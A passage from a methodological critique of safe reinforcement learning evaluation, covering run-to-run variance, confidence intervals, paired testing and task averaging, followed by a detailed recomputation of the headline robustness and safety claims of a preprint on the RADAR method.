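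### Training runs and the size of a difference

Henderson and colleagues also trained one algorithm ten times, changing only the random seed. When they averaged the runs in two groups of five, the two learning curves looked as if they came from different algorithms. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal and colleagues recommended reporting intervals instead of single scores, and averaging the middle half of the results, as Yun and colleagues did for lane keeping.

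Many recent papers on safe reinforcement learning still use few runs. Keswani et al. and Kwon et al. used three per method, Lim et al. and Amiri used five, and Tomilin et al. and Yun et al. used ten. Tetteh and Fleming used three, five and ten on the easy, medium and hard settings of MetaDrive.

A second group of MetaDrive runs provides an unusually direct measurement of chance variation. These runs were supposed to test a different calibration, but the change never took effect, so they repeated the original method. The catastrophe rates of the two groups differed by 7.5, 6.8 and 8.2 points on the three settings. The method's improvement over the baseline on the hardest setting was 12.2 points, not much more than these differences.

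The standard deviation of the catastrophe rate between training runs was about 12 points. With that much variation, the approximate margin of error on a difference between two methods is:

| Training runs per method | 95% margin on the difference |
| --- | --- |
| 3 | ±27 points |
| 5 | ±18 points |
| 10 | ±11 points |
| 20 | ±8 points |
| 50 | ±5 points |

More test episodes per policy would hardly help, because most of this variation comes from training.

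With very few runs, the method of calculating the interval matters. On the easy setting, the three baseline runs had catastrophe rates of 10%, 12% and 20%, and the three runs of the new method had 20%, 28% and 50%. Tetteh and Fleming's 95% interval for the increase runs from 5 to 35 percentage points, which excludes zero. They used a *bootstrap*, which repeatedly draws new samples from the observed runs, but three runs per method are very few to draw from. An exact *permutation test* instead divides the six results into two groups of three in all 20 possible ways. Two of the 20 divisions give a difference at least as large as the observed one, so the p-value is 0.10, and with three runs per method it can't be below 0.05.

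The interval should be for the difference between the methods, because their separate intervals can overlap even when the interval for the difference excludes zero. On the hardest setting, the separate 95% intervals are about 22% to 41% for the baseline and 13% to 26% for the new method, but the interval for the difference is a reduction of 3.2 to 21.8 percentage points.

### The same test for every method

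Testing all policies from the same starting states and with the same random events makes differences easier to detect. If two policies' results on the same episode have a correlation of 0.8 and equal variance, paired episodes estimate the average difference as precisely as five times as many unpaired ones. Pairing reduces only the error from test episodes, not the variation between training runs.

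Testing two policies with the same seed doesn't guarantee that they face the same conditions. MetaDrive can generate new traffic at every reset even when the seed is fixed, so Tetteh and Fleming fixed the traffic and started a fresh simulator for each episode. They found no working way to repeat a starting state in Bullet Safety-Gym, another simulator they used, so they ran 200 unpaired episodes per policy there instead of 50.

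Methods must also be compared on the same reward. On the race track, the new method's return was 31.8 late in training, but this included the bonus from CLIP. Without the bonus, its return in tests was 0.06. The baseline never received a bonus, so its training returns are on a different scale.

Researchers should also decide before the test which policies to count. On the race track, mean training cost in the final round was 20.9 for PPO-Lagrangian and 23.0 for CPO. Averaged over the last ten rounds, the costs were 41.4 and 26.5, which reverses the order. Researchers should also decide in advance whether to count runs that crash. The version without the CLIP term in the penalty had a mean cost of 40.7 with one run that stopped early and 37.6 without that run. The version with the term had a mean cost of 40.2, so which version has the lower cost depends on whether that run counts.

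### Averages across tasks

Combining tasks into one score can also reverse a result. Tetteh and Fleming report the three MetaDrive settings separately, and two simple ways of combining them disagree:

| | PPO-Lagrangian | New method |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 14.0% | 32.7% |
| Medium | 26.0% | 28.0% |
| Hard | 31.6% | 19.4% |
| Average of the three settings | 23.9% | 26.7% |
| All 900 episodes pooled | 27.1% | 24.0% |

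The new method wins when the episodes are pooled because more than half of them came from the hard setting. That weight only reflects how many policies the researchers trained, and nothing about driving justifies it.

An extreme result on one task can also dominate an average. On Keswani and colleagues' nine Safety-Gymnasium tasks, BCQ-Lagrangian had a mean cost of 12.6 times the limit, slightly worse than CPQ's 11.5, but its median was 4.7, better than CPQ's 6.3. One running task, where its cost was 57 times the limit, accounts for half of BCQ-Lagrangian's total.

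The median or the average of the middle half is more stable than the mean, but for safety the extreme task may matter most. An average can also hide a failure when no task has an extreme result. LSPC's average cost on eight other tasks was 0.32 of the limit, although its cost on one of them was twice the limit. Papers that report a robust average should therefore also report how many tasks exceeded the limit, and preferably the result for each task.

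### What the conditions cost

One objection is that few research groups have enough compute for all this. Training five methods three times each takes 15 runs. Training each method ten times at each of four budgets takes 200, and five new adversaries for every resulting policy add another 1,000.

But many of the conditions require no extra training. Recording distance travelled, reporting every run, calculating intervals on differences and listing results by task take almost no extra work. A same-return comparison can use existing training records. Testing also takes few steps compared with training. On the race track, 50 test episodes of 1,000 steps each amount to 5% of a one-million-step training run. Tuning the two numbers in the lane-keeping rule on a 20-by-20 grid, with ten drives for each combination, takes 800,000 steps, which is less than one such training run.

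Most of the work goes into tuning, additional training runs and new adversaries. Researchers can reduce the work on adversaries by starting with attacks that take little compute, such as a constant push. If a policy already breaks the safety requirement under such an attack, they can reject it without testing a stronger adversary. Only the policies that pass need the full search, with equal effort for each. Researchers can also start the return–cost curve with two cost limits and add more only for methods whose results are close.

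Comparing fewer methods is often the easiest way to make room for more runs of each. Tetteh and Fleming's main race-track experiment compared 11 methods on three tracks, with three runs per method on each track, for a total of 99 training runs. With three methods, the same total would have allowed 11 runs per method on each track.

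## A published claim recomputed

*Robust Adversarial Training for Sequential Decision Making in Safety-Critical Cyber-Physical Systems* claims in its abstract that RADAR achieves up to 35% higher worst-case return and over 80% fewer safety violations than strong baselines. Both figures follow from numbers in the preprint, but the first comes from the lane task and the second from the voltage task. Each compares RADAR with a baseline that did worse than three others on the same measure.

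Recomputing the claim is practice in reading published numbers. It can't show which method is best, because it uses only one author's own results, which have not been peer reviewed.

### Two versions and seven baselines

The text Amiri posted in March 2026 is a revision. It refers to an "original manuscript" with four baselines, adds three more, and doesn't mention any changes to the original numbers. The figures below come from the revised text, and a second full copy has the same tables.

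| Method | Disturbances in training | Uses the safety cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard RL | none | no |
| Standard adversarial training | a separate attack at each step | no |
| RARL | an adversary with memory | no |
| CPO | none | yes |
| SA-MDP (added) | false observations at each step | no |
| RS-RL (added) | random noise on observations | no |
| RSRL (added) | a separate attack at each step | yes |
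| RADAR | an adversary with memory | yes |

RARL (robust adversarial reinforcement learning) trains a policy and an adversary against each other. RS-RL is the smoothing method mentioned earlier. RSRL is the closest baseline to RADAR because it is the only one that both trains against attacks and uses the safety cost. Unlike RADAR, it uses an adversary without memory, and it shapes the cost differently.

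The revision kept several claims from the original comparison. It still calls RARL "the best baseline", although all three added methods have a higher worst-case return. It also puts RADAR's lead over every baseline at 12% to 35%, although by its own figures the lead over RSRL is 6.7%. The SSRN record of the preprint, posted in April, repeats the 35% and 80% figures in its abstract.

### From 35% to 6.7%

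The 35% comes from the lane task with steering disturbances of up to 0.1 rad. "Worst-case return" here means the average of five minima, each over 100 episodes. It is not a lower bound, although the text calls it one.

| Method | Nominal return | Worst-case return | RADAR's lead, points | RADAR's lead, percent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RARL | not given | 164.2 | 57.5 | 35% |
| RS-RL | 214.2 | 182.6 | 39.1 | 21% |
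| SA-MDP | 233.1 | 189.4 | 32.3 | 17% |
| RSRL | 239.2 | 207.8 | 13.9 | 6.7% |
| RADAR | 242.5 | 221.7 | | |

RADAR's worst-case return has a standard deviation of 7.3 across the five runs, but the text gives none for RSRL. If RSRL's runs varied as much as RARL's (a standard deviation of 9.1), the 95% interval for RADAR's lead over RSRL would be about 2 to 26 points. In that case, the lead is probably real but could be very small.

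The preprint's results include gains larger than "up to 35%". Standard adversarial training lost 52% of its return under the same attack, which leaves at most 118, so RADAR's 221.7 is at least 88% higher. Another passage reports that RADAR's worst-case return was 1.8 times RARL's under the largest disturbance. In the voltage task, RARL lost 41% of its return under attack and RADAR lost 19%, so RADAR ended up 37% higher if both started from the same nominal return.

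An "up to" figure leaves out the least favourable comparison, which is the one someone choosing between methods needs. *Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (2026), a paper on robust driving policies, states its main improvement as at least 22.66% across all cases. The equivalent claim for RADAR's lane return at 0.1 rad would be "at least 6.7%".

RADAR's lead over RARL is also hard to attribute. With perfect training, RARL would have the highest possible worst-case expected return, because that is what it maximises. Adding a safety constraint can only rule out policies, so it can't raise that maximum. The gap must therefore come from how well each method trained, from differences in their adversaries, or from measuring the minimum return over episodes instead of the expected return.

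Amiri's explanation is that the constraint keeps the policy away from states that an adversary could exploit. This is plausible in the lane task, where the penalty on departures and the reward both push the car towards the centre. RADAR also trained against an adversary with the same objective as the test adversary, to lower return and raise cost, while RARL's training adversary only lowered return.

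### From 80% to 19%

The 80% comes from the unsafe-step rate in the voltage task.

| Method | Lane, unsafe steps | Voltage, unsafe steps | RADAR's reduction, lane | RADAR's reduction, voltage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standard RL | 47.6% | not given | 91% | |
| RARL | not given | 28.3% | | 80% |
| RS-RL | 11.4% | 13.2% | 63% | 58% |
| SA-MDP | 8.9% | 10.1% | 53% | 45% |
| RSRL | 5.8% | 6.9% | 28% | 19% |
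| RADAR | 4.2% | 5.6% | | |

RARL's training includes no information about the voltage limits except what the reward implies. A method that penalises violations should have fewer of them than one that doesn't, so much of the 80% reduction may come from having a penalty at all. The reduction is 19% relative to RSRL, which also has a penalty.

That 19% is 1.3 percentage points, or about 4 of the 288 steps in a day. The standard deviations across the five runs are 1.1 points for RSRL and 0.9 for RADAR, so the 95% interval for the difference is −0.2 to 2.8 points. The data are therefore compatible with no difference. The evidence is somewhat stronger in the lane task, where the difference is 1.6 points and the interval is 0.4 to 2.8.

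Amiri also trained a version of RADAR whose adversary has no memory. This version had 41% more violations than the full method when the attack stayed correlated for more than 10 steps. Equivalently, the memory reduced violations by 29%, close to the 28% reduction against RSRL in the lane task. The two versions of RADAR differ only in the memory, so comparing them gives better evidence of its value than the 80% figure does.

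### Percentages of return need a meaningful zero

"Half the violation rate" has a clear meaning because a rate of zero means no violations, but a return has no such natural zero. The lane reward is never positive, yet Amiri reports returns as high as 245. A constant bonus at every step would explain this, but there is no mention of one in the text.

When all episodes have the same length, a constant bonus adds the same amount to every return. It changes neither the ranking of the policies nor the number of points between them, but it changes every percentage:

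| Added to every return | RADAR | RARL | RSRL | Lead over RARL | Lead over RSRL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| +500 | 721.7 | 664.2 | 707.8 | 8.7% | 2.0% |
| 0 (as published) | 221.7 | 164.2 | 207.8 | 35% | 6.7% |
| −100 | 121.7 | 64.2 | 107.8 | 90% | 13% |
| −250 | −28.3 | −85.8 | −42.2 | −67% | −33% |

All returns in the last row are negative, as the stated reward requires. The usual formula divides the difference in returns by the baseline's return, so RADAR's lead becomes a negative percentage even though RADAR is ahead by the same number of points.

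The preprint's measure of nominal performance has the same flaw. It subtracts the standard policy's return from the robust policy's, divides by the standard policy's return, and treats a negative result as a loss. If the standard policy earned −50 and the robust one −60, the formula would give +20%, which looks like an improvement.

Differences in points don't have this problem, and neither do ratios of two differences, because the constant cancels out. For example, RADAR's lead over RSRL is 24% of its lead over RARL in every row of the table. A constant doesn't affect Keswani and colleagues' scaled return either.

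In points, the drop from nominal to worst-case return is 20.8 for RADAR, 31.4 for RSRL, 31.6 for RS-RL and 43.7 for SA-MDP. Part of each drop is ordinary variation between episodes, because the nominal figure is a mean and the worst-case figure is a minimum. RADAR's drop is 8.6% of its nominal return, whereas the text gives 12%.

### Twenty-four bad drives against thirty-three

RADAR's episodic violation rate in the lane task is 24%, and RSRL's is 33%. If each figure came from a single run of 100 episodes, two equally safe policies would differ by at least this much about 16% of the time.

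Pooling five runs gives 120 bad drives out of 500 against 165 out of 500, and the p-value falls to about 0.002. But this treats all the drives in each group of 500 as independent. If the true rate varied between training runs with a standard deviation of only 6 percentage points, half of what Tetteh and Fleming found in MetaDrive, the p-value would rise above 0.05. The preprint gives no spread for its episodic rates, so readers can't tell how much the runs differed.

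A separate experiment, with disturbances correlated over 20 steps, gives the same 24% and 33% as the main table. The matching figures may therefore come from the same episodes, so they shouldn't count as a second confirmation.

The episodic rate can count either episodes with any violation or episodes over budget, and the two definitions lead to different accounts of the results. Under the first definition, lane-task drives with a violation average 35 unsafe steps with either method, and RADAR's advantage is that it has fewer such drives. In the voltage task, the same definition gives RADAR fewer days with a violation than RSRL (31% against 42%), but those days average slightly more unsafe steps (52 against 47).

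The lane returns can help to test this reading, if they are the stated reward plus a constant:

1. Each step beyond 1.5 m costs at least 2.25 points, so a drive with 35 such steps loses at least 79.
2. RADAR's lowest return was about 222, so a perfect drive would have to score at least 300.
3. RADAR's nominal return was only about 243, so the car would typically have been more than 0.5 m off centre on a straight road with no adversary.

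That seems unlikely for a trained policy. If the rate counts drives over budget instead, a drive is bad once it has 11 unsafe steps, and a perfect score could be about 250. But then even the worst drive could have only about 12 unsafe steps, so the drives within budget must have averaged about 7 for the overall average to reach the reported 8.4. This contradicts the preprint's statement that only 24% of drives contain any violation.

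Neither definition fits all the numbers well. A histogram of unsafe steps per drive would settle which one the preprint uses. The preprint instead shows one example drive per method, and in RADAR's example the car stays well inside the lane throughout.

### Baselines tested outside their design

SA-MDP and RS-RL defend against false sensor readings, but the lane adversary acts only on the steering. RS-RL makes accurate readings worse by adding noise to them. The lane results show how badly a defence against sensor errors can do against steering errors, but they don't show that either method is weak against false sensor readings.

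The voltage task is a fairer test because its adversary does falsify readings. RADAR reduces unsafe steps by less there, by 45% instead of 53% compared with SA-MDP and by 58% instead of 63% compared with RS-RL. However, neither baseline uses the safety cost in either task. Amiri also tuned RS-RL to a certified radius of 0.04, smaller than the test disturbance of 0.05, so the certificate doesn't cover the attack.

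A suitable extra baseline for the lane task would be a method designed for errors in the action, or the steering rule with two fixed numbers. For time-correlated attacks combined with safety constraints, the natural comparison is TCRL (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026), which trains constrained policies against disturbances that are coupled over time. Its absence is understandable because it was proposed a month before the preprint appeared, but its existence undermines the preprint's claim that existing work had treated robustness and safety separately.

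RARL may also have trained on a different set of disturbances than RADAR. One passage in the paper limits RADAR's adversary by the physical range of each sensor and RARL's by the L2 norm. Another applies the norm to both and adds the physical limits for RADAR. Under the first description, RADAR could have trained in the voltage task with all fourteen readings wrong by 0.05 pu, which gives an L2 norm of 0.19, nearly four times the 0.05 in the list of settings. Part of the 80% could then come from RADAR having trained against larger attacks.

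The preprint tries to compare the methods at equal safety, and reports that RADAR's worst-case return is 38% higher than RARL's when both have an unsafe-step rate of 5%. According to the text, the curves for both methods come from varying the cost budget. But RARL has no cost budget, so varying the budget can't affect its policy or unsafe-step rate. The figure's caption names RSRL, not RARL, as the other method whose budget varies, so it is unclear whether the 38% is relative to RARL or RSRL.

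The reference list swaps the entries for RS-RL and RSRL, which makes it harder to check the baselines against the published methods. Amiri reports tuning by grid search and using the same values for all methods "where applicable", but doesn't say whether each baseline had its own search.

### What the preprint does well

Amiri trains a new adversary for each evaluation, as a fair comparison requires, and also reports nominal returns, so readers can check whether robustness made normal driving worse. In the lane task, RADAR's mean nominal return is 2.8 points below standard RL's, with a standard error of about 5, so there is no measurable loss. RADAR's 3.3-point nominal lead over RSRL is also within chance variation, but RS-RL's 31-point loss is much too large to be chance.

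According to the preprint, all methods trained for 2 million steps, which took 12.3 hours of computing time for standard RL, 21.0 for RSRL and 22.4 for RADAR. A column labelled "steps per second" gives 162 for standard RL, but at that rate 12.3 hours would cover about 7 million steps. The values fit if the unit is thousands of steps per hour. The mistake affects every method equally, so RADAR still takes 1.8 times as long as standard RL and only 7% longer than RSRL.

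The abstract leaves out the most useful result, which is that RADAR's mean cost per drive is within the task's budget of 10 and RSRL's exceeds it. Each unsafe step in the lane task has a cost of 1, so the unsafe-step rates convert directly into mean costs per drive, 8.4 for RADAR and 11.6 for RSRL. This comparison doesn't depend on where zero falls on the return scale or on how a bad drive is defined.

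Five training runs leave some doubt about whether each method's mean cost is above or below the budget of 10, because the 95% intervals, 6.4 to 10.4 for RADAR and 9.4 to 13.8 for RSRL, both include it. A stronger adversary could also push RADAR's mean cost above 10, since fewer than two extra unsafe steps per drive would be enough.
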